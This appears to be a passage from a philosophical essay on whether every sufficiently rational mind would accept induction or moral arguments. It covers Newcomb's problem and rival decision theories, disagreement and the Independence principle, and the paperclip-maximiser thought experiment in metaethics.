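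Ahmed chose his definition to guarantee that anyone irrational could be argued out of their choices, so this claim is true by definition. He also requires that the person be intelligent enough to appreciate the argument. Carroll's Tortoise could grant that its choices defeat its ends, and that anyone in that position should change, and still not conclude that it should change. The guarantee therefore covers only minds that already draw inferences and care about getting what they want.

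Adding a preference for simple theories or an expectation that runs will continue would strengthen the definition. But the mirror-image reasoner would then count as irrational, and no argument from its own standards would persuade it, so the guarantee would fail. On Ahmed's definition as it stands, not every rational mind accepts induction.

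## Defining rationality by success at one's own goals

An obvious complaint about the anti-inductive reasoner is that it keeps failing, whatever it thinks of its own method. One participant in the 2013 thread based a definition on this complaint, counting something as sufficiently sane or intelligent if it is effective enough in the real world to threaten the speaker's values. The participant thought a paperclip maximiser and a flu virus would qualify but an anti-inductive AI would not.

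This criterion mentions no rule of inference, and anyone with something to protect has a reason to care about it. It also makes the claim that the anti-inductive AI is not sufficiently rational an empirical prediction that the AI would fail at its own goals. That prediction is plausible, because a machine that expects every working method to stop working would struggle to build anything.

The claim "Everything effective enough to threaten us accepts modus ponens" is false, because a virus can threaten us without having any beliefs. It spreads because variants that copy themselves well outnumber those that don't. Conversely, a prisoner who can follow any proof may be no threat to anyone. The criterion also depends on the speaker's values, since a powerful AI that shared them would not count as sane, while an equally capable AI with different values would.

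A natural change is to drop the threat and consider only agents that choose between options. A rational agent is then one that is good at getting what it wants.

### Yudkowsky's case for winning

Yudkowsky defended this standard in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008), where he wrote that "rational agents should WIN". By winning he meant achieving the agent's own goals, so someone who wants other people to be happy wins by making them happy. He contrasted this with sticking to a "ritual of cognition", an approved way of thinking, even when it predictably leads to losing. He argued that outcomes usually depend on what people do, regardless of how they decided to do it. He therefore advised working out what is reasonable from which agents do best.

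If rationality is defined by success at one's own goals, experience could overturn the claim that rational agents use any particular rule of reasoning, including Bayes's rule. Yudkowsky believed that Bayesian reasoning wins, but he saw that he couldn't define rationality both as winning and as Bayesian reasoning. He would give up Bayesian methods if they systematically earned less than some alternative, purely because of the choices they led to.

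### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published the best-known test of this standard in 1969. A person may take a closed box alone, or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the person to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. The person knows all this except what the predictor expected.

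The average results are:

- **One box:** 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- **Both boxes:** 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

*Evidential decision theory* ranks acts by averages like these, which treat the act as evidence about what is in the box. It favours taking one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. *Causal decision theory* ranks acts by what they cause. The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, so the choice can't change its contents. If the probability that the million is there is *p*, taking one box is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is.

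Yudkowsky would take one box because the people who do so leave rich. He thinks nobody should claim to be more rational than someone else while envying only that person's choice. By his account, the predictor responds only to the choice it expects, and people are free to choose either way, so it is not rewarding irrationality as it would be if it paid people for having a certain gene.

### Who had the chance of a million

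David Lewis, who would have taken both boxes, answered the taunt in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). He said that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because the predictor had already reserved it for people it expected to choose irrationally. A two-boxer who wishes to have been the sort of person who gets a full box is envying the one-boxer's options.

Suppose a thousand people take one box and a thousand take both. The same results then support either side:

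| People compared | One-boxers' average | Two-boxers' average |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Those whose closed box was full (990 and 10 people) | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Those whose closed box was empty (10 and 990 people) | $0 | $1,000 |

Schwarz, in a blog post also called *Why ain'cha rich?*, explains why the figures can't settle the argument. Comparing agents' success is informative only if they face the same choice, and the two sides disagree about what makes choices the same. Evidential theorists group people by the information they had, which gives the first row. Causal theorists such as Schwarz group them by everything outside their control, including the contents of the box, which gives the other two rows. Schwarz admits that he can't justify his grouping without assuming his own theory, and says his opponents can't justify theirs either.

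Lewis had also conceded a standoff. He imagined a predictor who puts a million in the box only for people it expects to choose irrationally by evidential standards. If people believe that one choice goes with a million, evidential decision theory recommends that choice, which makes it rational by those standards. Such a predictor is therefore possible only if it takes people by surprise. This lets one-boxers consistently deny Lewis's claim that a predictor could knowingly make rational people poorer than irrational ones.

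Long-run winnings don't always favour evidential decision theory. In a case that Schwarz takes from Frank Arntzenius, the Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90 per cent of games. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before betting, people learn from a perfect predictor whether they will win their bet. Either way, the Red Sox bet has the better payoff, so evidential theorists always choose it and lose an average of 70 cents a game. Causal theorists bet on the Yankees and gain an average of 70 cents. Ahmed defends evidential theory by arguing that we should compare people with the same information, but this brings back the disagreement over grouping.

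Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), tried to say when success reflects good choices. In his Coin Toss example, a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice, depending on a fair coin, and people can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Those who take it for free gain an average of $1,000 a month, and those who pay lose an average of $2,000. Everyone had the same chances, so the difference reflects their choices. In another example, an observer fills the closed box for people with blue eyes. If blue-eyed people usually take one box and others take both, the one-boxers get rich because of their eye colour, and they still leave $1,000 behind each time. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem is like this, with some feature of the brain in place of eye colour.

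He then added a predictor and a light to Coin Toss. Evidential theorists who look at the light will want to buy the box whatever the light shows, although beforehand they would rather take it for free. So they pay $2,000 to avoid looking, and end up losing an average of $1,000 a month. Causal theorists look, take the box for free and gain $1,000. In his reply, *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, Ahmed argues that the example could describe any of four problems, and that evidential theorists do at least as well as causal theorists in each.

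Ahmed has also questioned the idea of opportunity. In a *Frankfurt case*, a person chooses freely, but a hidden device would have forced the same choice if they had been about to choose otherwise. Philosophers who use such cases typically say that this person had no opportunity to do anything else. In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed (2019) argues that anyone who agrees can't also defend two-boxers by saying that two-boxers had no opportunity to get a million.

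### Measuring a theory by what happens when everyone follows it

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that philosophers often declare one theory better without defining good performance. He proposes a common measure, which is the average amount that people would receive if a policy-maker got the whole population to follow a theory, for instance through education. Let Δ be the increase in the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing when everyone follows causal instead of evidential decision theory. Then

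average under causal theory − average under evidential theory = $1,000 − Δ × $1,000,000.

Causal decision theory does better only if Δ is below 0.001, the ratio of the two sums of money. The size of Δ depends on how the predictor works. If it uses only people's age, sex and schooling before the policy began, teaching them a new theory won't change its predictions, and Δ is zero. If it also uses eye movements or brain activity, and these depend on the theory a person follows, Δ may be close to 1.

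In Newcomb's problem, a predictor's past accuracy of 99 per cent isn't enough to determine whether people would earn more by learning to take one box or both. Suppose it uses only people's backgrounds and expects half of them to take one box. If everyone then learns to take both, they average $501,000, compared with $500,000 if everyone learns to take one. But if the predictor remains 99 per cent accurate after everyone has learned, the averages are $11,000 for taking both and $990,000 for taking one.

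Sjölander's measure improves on the earlier comparisons because both sides can calculate it and agree on the result. It assumes that people have accurate beliefs about the set-up, and that the predictor treats theories alike if they recommend the same act. A causal theorist can accept this and still take both boxes. As Yudkowsky noted, causal theorists already agree that people should commit to taking one box if they can do so before the prediction. Sjölander's result shows which theory to teach, but the two sides disagree about what to do once the predictor has left.

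Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, also thinks the answer depends on how the predictor works. He argues that people should take both boxes if the predictor uses ordinary statistical patterns. Such predictors could exist today and be accurate enough for the two theories to disagree. He thinks a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate people's thoughts, so participants couldn't tell whether they were the real person or the simulation. A simulated person who decides on one box causes the predictor to put the million in it, so even causal decision theory recommends taking one box. An evidential theorist could accept Neal's description of the realistic predictors but would still take one box, because Neal's case for taking both relies on causal intuitions.

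### Trivial goals

Even if everyone agreed on how to count winnings, the standard would classify too many things as rational. The program that prints "2+2=5" succeeds every time if printing "2+2=5" is its goal, even though it infers nothing. A reasoner that predicts badly can also meet the standard if it has the right goal. When every number of red balls is equally likely, the mirror-image reasoner guesses the fourth ball wrongly 70 per cent of the time, so if it enjoys being surprised, it gets what it wants in most games.

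Yudkowsky's rule is that people should change their methods and keep their goals. He said that changing goals to protect a method is like deciding to prefer $1,000 to $1,000,000 so that two-boxing looks better. His rule excludes this kind of cheating, but it doesn't exclude a system whose goal was trivial from the start.

One problem is that people can describe almost anything as having a goal. If a stone's goal is to stay where it is, it succeeds perfectly. We could require evidence that a system has the goal, such as a change in its behaviour when something obstructs that goal. This excludes the stone but not a thermostat, which turns up the heating when an open window cools the room.

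Counting successes is also unfair to ambitious agents. A doctor looking for a cure for a fatal disease may fail for a whole career while the thermostat succeeds every day. It would be fairer to compare each agent with the best anyone could do with the same goal and resources. The doctor might then score well, but the thermostat would still get a perfect score, because nobody could do its job better.

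The usual fix is to test how well a system would do with many different goals. A thermostat can't play chess or run a hospital, so it fails. But this test no longer measures success at the system's own goals, and somebody has to decide how much weight each goal gets, as Legg and Hutter had to for environments.

### Luck and hostile surroundings

About a quarter of the time, someone who foolishly pays for the box in a single round of Coin Toss ends up richer than someone who takes another box for free. According to *Rationality is not (exactly) Winning*, the original slogan was "rationality is systematized winning", which people tended to shorten. The full version allowed for luck, because a systematic winner has a method that wins reliably, and one lucky result is little evidence of such a method.

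One way to remove luck is to judge agents by the success they could expect when they chose. But expected success depends on probabilities. If these are the agent's own, the anti-inductive reasoner passes again, since it fully expects its method to work next time. If they are a reasonable person's, "reasonable" needs defining, just as "sensible prior" did.

Averaging over many rounds avoids this, but even a reliable method's success can depend on its surroundings. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* describes a demon that scans people's brains and tortures anyone whose rational capacities exceed a low minimum. In the demon's world, the people who do best are poor reasoners. It would be odd to call them rational, because the demon punishes an ability regardless of how people use it.

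In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares try to set such cases aside. Under their theory, people should choose as if they were choosing the output of their decision procedure everywhere it is used, including in a predictor's model of them. They think this theory does at least as well as its rivals in every "fair" problem, where people have accurate beliefs and the outcome depends only on how they behave in that problem. The demon's world would not be fair in this sense, but they count Newcomb's problem as fair. They admit that they have no formal definition of fairness.

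Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, constructs a problem that seems fair but in which any chosen theory can lose. A person may take an open box containing $1,000 or a closed box, but not both. The closed box contains $2,000 if the theory forbids taking it and is empty if the theory permits it. If the theory recommends the open box, its followers get $1,000 and anyone who takes the closed box gets $2,000. If it recommends the closed box, its followers get nothing and anyone who takes the open box gets $1,000. Nobody has to predict or examine the person choosing, and everyone faces the same boxes.

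Skalse considers the reply that followers of different theories don't face the same problem. If they know which theory they follow, they will expect different choices from themselves, and so may hold different beliefs about how their choices relate to what is in the boxes. But the same reply would also rule out comparing one-boxers with two-boxers when each knows which theory they follow.

If every theory loses somewhere, "rational agents win" must mean they win across some range of problems, with some weight on each. If the weights matched how often people meet each problem, Newcomb's problem would count for almost nothing.

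## Judging whether a mind that disagrees meets the criterion

Suppose a criterion has passed every test for circularity, and a mind that seems to meet it rejects the target argument. Anyone who has claimed that every mind that meets the criterion accepts the argument must either give up the claim or deny that this mind meets the criterion. The denial is sometimes correct, because people can misjudge a mind at first. But if the only reason for the denial is that the mind rejected the argument, the criterion is being applied circularly.

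### Inspecting how the mind works

In the comments on *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science*, TheAncientGeek pointed out that people can judge a mind by inspecting its code, not only by its answers. If the mind seems to have everything it needs and still resists arguments that convince us, "it may well be we who are wrong". The commenter who had complained of a dodge replied, half joking, that there were plenty of minds around and asked for detailed instructions on inspecting their code.

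Inspecting a program is more practical than inspecting a neighbour, but even complete access to the code may not settle the matter. Suppose a program at the urn has drawn three red balls and gives red a probability of 1/5. An inspector might find that a faulty camera records red balls as white. The program then learns in the ordinary way but from wrong data, and everyone can agree that it needs repair. Or the inspector might find the mirror-image rule, running as its programmer intended. The inspector then knows why the program gives 1/5 but still has to decide, without help from the code, whether reasoning that way is a fault.

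### Independence and the restaurant bill

Philosophers who study disagreement have a rule that Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (2011), calls *Independence*. People who assess someone else's belief to decide whether to change their own shouldn't rely on the reasoning behind their own belief. The rule is meant to stop people from arguing "she disagrees with me about P, but P is true, so I can ignore her", which would let them dismiss a whole profession of experts. Applying a criterion of rationality means classifying another mind rather than deciding whether to change one's own, but both require assessing the dissenter's competence without begging the question.

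Christensen's main example is a restaurant bill. A diner and her friend agree that the bill is $71.20. Each adds a 20 per cent tip, halves the total and rounds up to the nearest dollar in their head. She gets $43, which is correct, and he gets $45. When they have disagreed before and checked with a calculator, they have been right equally often. Christensen thinks she should become much less confident in her answer, and should hardly favour $43 over $45. Most of his opponents agree about this case.

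Now suppose that both have checked their answers repeatedly, on paper and with a calculator, and still announce $43 and $45. Many people feel that she may stay confident. Independence forbids her to trust her own sums, but Christensen answers that she can use facts about her reasoning without using the reasoning itself. Two people who check so carefully almost never get different answers, so something odd must have happened. Perhaps one of them is joking, drunk or only pretending to check. She can rule out most of these possibilities for herself but not for him.

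Some invented figures show how much difference this makes. Suppose each has a 5 per cent chance of a slip in mental arithmetic, and there is a one in a thousand chance that he is joking or not really trying, which she can rule out in her own case. She is then right in about 50.5 per cent of the cases where exactly one of them is wrong. If careful checking cuts the chance of a slip to one in 100,000, she is right in about 99 per cent of them. She could have worked this out before seeing the bill, since the calculation doesn't use the $43 figure.

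In an earlier version of the example, the friend says that each share is $450, far more than the whole bill. Martin (2020), in *What does determining that a disagreement is not a 'peer disagreement' mean?*, explains Christensen's view that the diner may conclude her friend has gone wrong, because she knows by common sense that a share can't exceed the total. She doesn't have to rely on the disputed arithmetic that gave her $43.

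Martin objects that she has still assumed that common sense is a proper standard for questions about bills. On this view no assessment is impartial, because every verdict on a dissenter depends on standards the judge already held. That seems right, but it does little harm when both sides hold the standard, since it is then neutral between them even if it isn't neutral among all possible minds. Here the friend presumably agrees that half a bill is smaller than the whole bill.

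Deciding how much a judge must set aside is harder. Setting aside only the conclusion is too little, because the diner could then reject her friend's $45 by arguing that each share is $42.72 before rounding. But if she set aside everything that supports her belief, she would have nothing left to assess him with. Christensen tentatively suggests setting aside only what is in dispute. If her friend accepts the figure of $42.72 and still insists on $45, she may use that figure against him.

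### When the dispute leaves nothing to judge with

Moral questions are harder than arithmetic to separate from the rest of what a person believes. In an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, Ann and Beth are at opposite ends of the political spectrum. They disagree about abortion, whether human beings have souls, and how much rights matter in ethics. Ann can set aside her reasoning about abortion and still think Beth unreliable, because she thinks Beth is wrong about most of the related questions. Elga concludes that Ann need not treat Beth as an equal on abortion.

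This is a risky conclusion for anyone applying a criterion, because Beth can discount Ann in the same way. If each chose a panel of competent moral judges by this method, each panel would mostly agree with the person who chose it, and neither panel's agreement would be good evidence.

Ann could instead set aside the whole cluster of related questions. Elga thinks there would then be no fact about how reliable she considers Beth, because too much of her outlook would be gone. Christensen is less sure, since Ann would still know that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments. Elga answers this kind of point by saying that Ann's views about which abilities make someone good at ethics are part of the outlook she has set aside. Christensen adds that the grounds for assessing the other person shrink gradually as a dispute widens.

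Vavova (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*, argues that Independence doesn't force people to defer to moral monsters, because it removes reasons for counting a dissenter as an equal as well as many of the reasons for dismissing one. If all we know about two strangers is that they are human and have radically different worldviews, we can't be at all confident that they are equally reliable. A political ally who disagrees with us only about abortion should worry us more than a homicidal sociopath who disputes every moral claim we make, because we have far more independent reason to respect the ally's judgement.

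One of Vavova's examples is a counter-inductivist who reasons like the anti-inductive minds in the 2013 thread and thinks the world will end tomorrow. Once we set aside induction, we have almost nothing left to assess this person with. The right response then depends on where the burden of proof lies. Christensen considers a rule that people must move towards a dissenter's view unless they have independent reason to think themselves more reliable. He imagines a man in a foil hat who says most people are deluded and only those in foil hats can think clearly. If such a man disputed nearly everything we believe, we would have no independent reason left, and the rule would make us doubt nearly everything.

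Christensen therefore prefers a rule that people must revise their beliefs toward a dissenter's only to the extent that they have good independent reason to think the dissenter equally reliable. The man in the foil hat gives them no such reason. Nathan King objects that it is hard to see how people can rationally keep a belief if they have no view about whether they are more likely to be right than the person who denies it. Vavova replies that King's demand is too strong for a theory of disagreement, because it leads to scepticism about everything, moral or not.

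Vavova's reply is a convincing defence of people who keep their beliefs, but it doesn't help someone who claims that every sufficiently rational mind uses induction. That person has to show that the counter-inductivist fails the criterion, and Vavova shows only that we need not defer to the counter-inductivist. She is careful about this difference in a more modest example, where two people disagree about whether an ice jam is causing a leak. She says that someone who knows nothing about the other person's experience can't conclude that she is better placed to judge. The counter-inductivist can also use Vavova's argument, having no more independent reason to defer to us than we have to defer in return.

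### Lord's objections

Lord's *From Independence to Conciliationism* (2013) argues that Independence is false. In his example, a tenant at 10 Maple Street keeps receiving letters for Adams, who moved out without telling the post office. Priscilla, who sorts the mail, reasonably believes that Adams still lives there. Under Independence, the tenant may discount Priscilla's opinion on the grounds that the tenant has more evidence, but may not cite that evidence.

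The whistle would indeed be absurd. But Priscilla meets any plausible criterion of rationality, because she has reasoned well from the envelopes and would presumably change her mind if she saw the lease. Her mistake gives the tenant a reason to share evidence with her, not to think her less rational. Christensen's suggestion to set aside only what is in dispute may also help, since Priscilla has never seen the lease and so doesn't dispute it. But he admits he hasn't worked out how to treat steps that a dissenter has neither accepted nor denied.

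In another of Lord's examples, both people have the same evidence. John, a professional philosopher, and his student Ben read the same passage and disagree about the conclusion of its argument. Lord thinks John may point to the sentences that settle the matter and count Ben's answer against him. This view is harder to reject, because examiners regularly treat wrong answers as evidence of incompetence.

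If other evidence already supports an argument, a mind's rejection of it can be some evidence that the mind reasons badly. But anyone who excludes the mind for that reason can't then cite the agreement of the remaining minds as evidence for the argument. Similarly, examiners who fail candidates for disagreeing with the answer key don't cite the agreement of those who passed as evidence that the key is right.

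Lord concedes that his examples do not refute a weaker principle, which restricts people only when they already regard the dissenter as equally well informed and equally reliable. He argues that this principle is probably false too. Even if it were true, it would help little here, because the judge is trying to find out how reliable the dissenter is.

### Kelly's objections

Thomas Kelly objects that Independence makes people ignore evidence. In a case that Christensen discusses, two people, Right and Wrong, have the same evidence, which supports a credence of 0.2 in some claim. Right arrives at 0.2 and Wrong at 0.8. If they regard each other as equals and average their credences, both end up at 0.5, as if it didn't matter which of them had read the evidence properly. In a companion case, people who start at 0.7 and 0.9 settle on 0.8, although the evidence still supports 0.2.

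Christensen replies that splitting the difference responds only to the news of the disagreement. Wrong still has the original evidence, which is a reason to go all the way down to 0.2, so a credence of 0.5 is less rational for him than for Right. This seems a fair answer to Kelly. The companion case shows that two people can agree on 0.8 after talking to each other even though neither read the evidence correctly, so a judge who wants to use agreement as evidence should record people's opinions before they confer.

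Kelly also describes a graduate seminar in which a stranger disputes one claim after another. It seems wrong to become unsure of all of them, and more natural to conclude that the stranger is unreliable. Christensen shows that Independence allows this by using an example about almanacs. Suppose that 99 per cent of almanacs are right 98 per cent of the time, and the rest are right 1 per cent of the time. A man has excellent reason to believe that his own is one of the good ones, but knows nothing special about a stranger's. If they look up yes-or-no questions, the two books make mistakes independently, and the books disagree every time, the figures are:

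| Disagreements so far | Chance that the stranger's almanac is a bad one | Chance that the man's almanac is right about the first question |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1% | 98% |
| one | 20% | 60% |
| two | 86% | 93% |
| three | 99.4% | 99.7% |

The man should lose confidence after one disagreement and regain it after a few more. He never assumes that any particular answer in his almanac is right, but he needs a separate reason to trust his almanac more than the stranger's. Without one, he could conclude from repeated disagreement that one of the books was probably bad, but not which one. The ordinary learner and the mirror-image reasoner are in the same position at the urn, unless one of them has evidence about the urns that the other would accept.

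Kelly thinks people should weigh everything together, including their original reasons and the fact that someone disagrees. Christensen objects that this doesn't work when the original reasons entail the answer. The bill and the tip entail that each share is $43, so if the diner gave that reasoning its full weight, even a roomful of accountants who disagreed with her couldn't rationally lower her confidence. He compares her to someone in a drug trial who may have taken a pill that ruins algebraic reasoning without the person noticing. That person should doubt an algebraic answer, however obvious it seems, and can do so only by partly setting aside the algebra behind it.

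In *Conciliation without Command* (2026), Chaturvedi and Kashyap accept this objection and conclude that any defensible version of Kelly's view needs something like Independence. They mainly argue against Fabienne Peter, who thinks people should take their peers' disagreement seriously because peers are accountable to one another. Chaturvedi and Kashyap think people should do so because each person needs to deal with evidence of their own mistakes, a reason that applies even when the dissenter is absent and can't demand anything. If they are right, a judge can't ignore a dissenting mind merely because it can't demand a response.

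### What to set aside and what to report

In a local dispute, a judge should set aside the target argument and the steps that the dissenter rejects, but may use everything else. Vann McGee rejects modus ponens for some nested conditionals, but he and his critics agree about enough other logic to judge his competence by it, and on that evidence he is plainly a competent logician. Anyone who claims that all competent logicians accept modus ponens without exception should therefore count him as a counterexample. It also helps to write down the grounds for excluding a mind before finding out whether it accepts the argument.

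The best evidence in a local dispute is usually a record of performance on questions that both sides agree how to mark. Small differences in such a record can matter. If one reasoner is right about 99 per cent of yes-or-no questions and another about 95 per cent, and their mistakes are independent, the better one is right in 84 per cent of the cases where they disagree. But a good record in arithmetic is little evidence of good moral judgement unless both sides agree that the two are correlated.

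A record also measures accuracy, which doesn't always go with good reasoning. Chaturvedi and Kashyap mention Christensen's distinction between *accuracy-peers*, whose judgements indicate how the world is, as thermometers indicate temperature, and *rationality-peers*, whose judgements indicate what good reasoning would support. The mirror-image reasoner, for instance, does well when every urn holds five balls of each colour, even if it had no good reason to expect such urns. Whoever applies a criterion needs to know whether it requires accurate answers or good reasoning.

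A track record cannot be neutral evidence in a dispute about induction, because using past scores to judge the answer to the next question is itself induction. Like a rule-circular defence of induction, a verdict based on that record can reassure only people who already trust induction.

When a dispute is as wide as this, or is about a whole moral outlook, the judge should set aside the entire disputed outlook and imagine a third person who knows only what is left. If that person couldn't tell which side was more reliable, the judge should report that nobody can apply the criterion neutrally in this case. The judge can still give a verdict, as long as the report names the disputed standards on which the verdict depends.

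Admitting that a dissenter's status is unresolved may weaken the evidence less than people expect. Suppose nine of the ten judges in the earlier example accept an argument and one rejects it. With the same chances as before, that result is still about 40 times as likely for a sound argument as for an unsound one. If there were independent grounds for excluding the dissenter, the ratio for the other nine's agreement would be about 200. Anyone who can't tell whether the dissenter meets the criterion should report both figures.

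## Would every sufficiently rational mind accept moral arguments?

Most people in the 2013 thread were less interested in modus ponens than in whether a mind that reasons well enough to do physics would also accept that killing people is wrong. "Accept" is ambiguous, because a mind could believe the conclusion of a moral argument without acting on it. The thread's test case was the paperclip maximiser, which participants called Clippy.

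### What the paperclip maximiser knows

Defining sanity as a tendency to draw true conclusions did not settle the argument over Clippy. Clippy's defenders said that it knows what is moral but doesn't care. A critic in the comments on *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* asked how this differs from saying that a creationist knows what the critic believes but doesn't care.

One defender said that Clippy knows what is moral in the sense that it can predict what people will approve of. This doesn't answer the critic, because a well-read creationist can predict what geologists will say about a rock and still be wrong about its age. Another defender gave the better answer that creationists make false predictions about matters such as antibiotic resistance, whereas Clippy could predict every event correctly and still want paperclips.

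Someone then suggested that Clippy mistakenly believes morality consists of making paperclips. The reply was that this could mean either that Clippy misunderstands the English word "moral" or that it thinks making paperclips promotes life and consciousness. The Clippy that people worry about understands the word and knows what its factories do to living things, but keeps making paperclips.

Another commenter compared morality to language. Suppose all humans had always spoken one language and called it "the Language". If aliens arrived and talked to each other, philosophers might argue about whether the aliens had the Language. The word "morality" could likewise mean either our values or values in general, and in the second sense Clippy has a morality of its own.

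Participants gave different verdicts on Clippy because they started with different views of what a moral claim says:

| What a moral claim describes | Does Clippy miss moral truths? | Would knowing them change what it does? |
|---|---|---|
| What human beings value | No, it can learn this by studying people | No |
| What the speaker's own goals require | No, and for Clippy they require paperclips | No, it already acts on them |
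| A fact that doesn't depend on anyone's goals and need not motivate anyone | Not if it can discover such facts | No |
| A fact that doesn't depend on anyone's goals and moves everyone who grasps it | Yes, as long as it keeps making paperclips | Yes |

On another view, moral claims express attitudes and don't describe anything, so there are no moral facts for Clippy to miss. We therefore can't use "draws true conclusions" to judge whether Clippy is sane until we have chosen a theory of morality. If we choose the theory to get the verdict we want, our reasoning is circular, whether we want Clippy to pass or fail.

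### Whether rational desires converge

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith tried to show how moral facts could apply to everyone without being mysterious. He proposed that something is desirable if all fully rational agents would want it. Such agents have no false beliefs, have all the relevant true ones and deliberate correctly. They also imagine their options vividly, aren't depressed or apathetic, and have desires that form a coherent and unified set. None of these conditions requires a particular desire, but Smith hoped that agents who met them all would come to want the same things.

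Smith needed every possible rational agent to converge, including any rational paperclip maximisers. Agreement among all actual people would not be enough, as Smith (2024) explains in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*. If everyone alive happened to want only pleasure, their agreement would be an accident, and people in some other possible world might all want something else.

Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, pointed out that the claim depends on what counts as deliberating properly. If people count as deliberating properly only when they reach certain approved conclusions, the definition guarantees their agreement. Smith had avoided such a definition, so he needed another reason to expect agreement.

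Smith did not need everyone to have the same tastes. People who prefer beer and people who prefer wine can agree that anyone who likes wine has a reason to visit a good wine bar. Sobel distinguishes tastes from desires he calls ideals, using an example from Allan Gibbard. Gibbard dislikes spinach but would happily eat it if he came to like it, whereas he wants himself not to be cruel even if he came to want to be. Sobel argues that Smith's rational agents would have to agree on which desires are ideals and then have the same ideals. Clippy could treat paperclips as an ideal, and want itself to go on making them even if it lost its enthusiasm.

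Smith's main evidence for convergence was that moral arguments tend to produce agreement and have helped end disputes that once seemed hopeless. Sobel answered that many of these arguments contained errors of fact or logic, and that others succeeded because the people who might have objected could not. Many of the arguments also took place among people who already shared an upbringing and a moral vocabulary. To support his claim, Smith would need cases in which radically different cultures came to agree because the arguments were good.

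Smith also agreed with Derek Parfit's 1984 remark that belief in God had held back moral reasoning and that non-religious ethics was too young for anyone to predict whether it would reach agreement as mathematics does. Sobel noted that this weakens Smith's historical evidence, since much past moral agreement relied on religious authority. It would not help to count only the people who happen to exist, "as if we could make ourselves right by killing dissenters". Sobel's criticism seems right. Smith has since conceded that his original defence failed, though he credits a related objection by Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath.

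To explain the failure, Smith imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names recall Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each considers the other's premises carefully and finds grounds to reject them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible, while Shcanlon ends up thinking that morality consists of principles people could agree on. Smith can't identify the ideal reasoner as the one whose premises lead to moral knowledge, because he was using the agreement of ideal reasoners to show that moral knowledge exists. In 1994 he had tried to exclude people guilty of "group-think" or "intellectual arrogance". That criterion was circular in application because, as he now admits, he couldn't say what either fault was without first assuming which desires ideal reasoners would share.

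Smith's new argument starts from what it is to be an agent. Some kinds of thing have their own standard of success. A good parasite is good at feeding off its host, whether or not anyone approves of parasites. Smith thinks agents have such a standard too, and that the best agents reliably do what they have most reason to do, in their actual circumstances and in others they might face. But an agent's later self might have different desires and undo its plans, and other agents might get in its way. Smith concludes that ideal agents would all want every agent to be able to learn and to get what it wants, and would want not to interfere with anyone. *The Ethics of Agency* (Smith 2025) presents the outcome as two moral principles that people must weigh against each other.

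This argument is better than the old one because an agent could want reliability without caring about morality. But the substitution test raises a difficulty, since a community of hermits who each wanted only to think calm thoughts would depend on one another even less than Smith's helpful agents do. If reliability is a reason to count helpfulness as part of ideal agency, it seems at least as good a reason to count modest desires. Clippy could also grant that it falls short of ideal agency and, like Enoch's shmagent, ask why that should matter to it.

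### Indifference to future Tuesdays

Parfit thought that some desires are irrational however well they fit with a person's other desires. His example was a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, and so would choose a painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. The man knows that he will regret this, but he doesn't care about the regret either.

Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, considers two accounts of what is wrong with a man who doesn't care about agony on future Tuesdays. The first is that he draws an arbitrary distinction, since pain feels the same on Tuesdays as on other days. But he could remove the distinction by ceasing to care about agony on any day, which would make him more consistent but no more sensible. Parfit therefore held the second account, that everyone has a reason to want to avoid future agony, whatever they want now.

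Sobel has replied in defense of the view that all reasons come from desires. He suggests that a person who will later have a reason to get something already has a reason to help bring it about. On Tuesday the man will want the pain to stop, so he has a reason now to avoid the operation. Chappell answers that this gives the man a reason to act but no reason to *want* to avoid agony. It also gives a future desire to count blades of grass the same standing as an equally strong desire to escape agony.

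Either account could be part of a criterion of rationality. If the criterion requires minds to care about agony as much as it deserves, all rational minds care about agony by definition. If it requires only that they avoid arbitrary distinctions, Clippy may meet it better than most humans, since it values all paperclips equally, whatever the day.

Parfit also hoped for agreement, and claimed in *On What Matters* (2011) that people would have similar beliefs about what matters under certain ideal conditions. They would know all the relevant non-normative facts (facts that don't concern what anyone ought to do), use the same normative concepts, understand the arguments, reflect on them carefully, and be free from distorting influences. None of these conditions mentions a moral belief, so "ideal" doesn't openly mean "right about morality".

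The condition about distorting influences could still make the definition depend on moral beliefs. It is harmless if we can identify the influence separately, for instance by finding that a landlord's views on rent change when he sells his houses. But if the only sign of distortion is that someone disagrees with us, Parfit's claim has the same fault as Wright's "whatever it takes" clauses. The condition about shared concepts could cause a similar problem, because Clippy may have no use for the idea of a reason that doesn't depend on its goals. If we exclude Clippy for that, the claim applies only to minds that already think about reasons as Parfit did. The claim is still not trivial, since as a prediction about human beings it could turn out to be false.

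The blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes and criticises a paper in which Sharon Street defended the Tuesday man. She noted that if his preferences changed at midnight, his Tuesday self would be in conflict with his self on other days, so she imagined Indy, whose attitude stays the same all week. On Tuesdays, Indy feels detached from pain, like a Buddhist monk on hot coals. Once we picture this in detail, Indy no longer seems obviously irrational. Street's example suggests that a perfectly coherent agent could have attitudes that at first look crazy.

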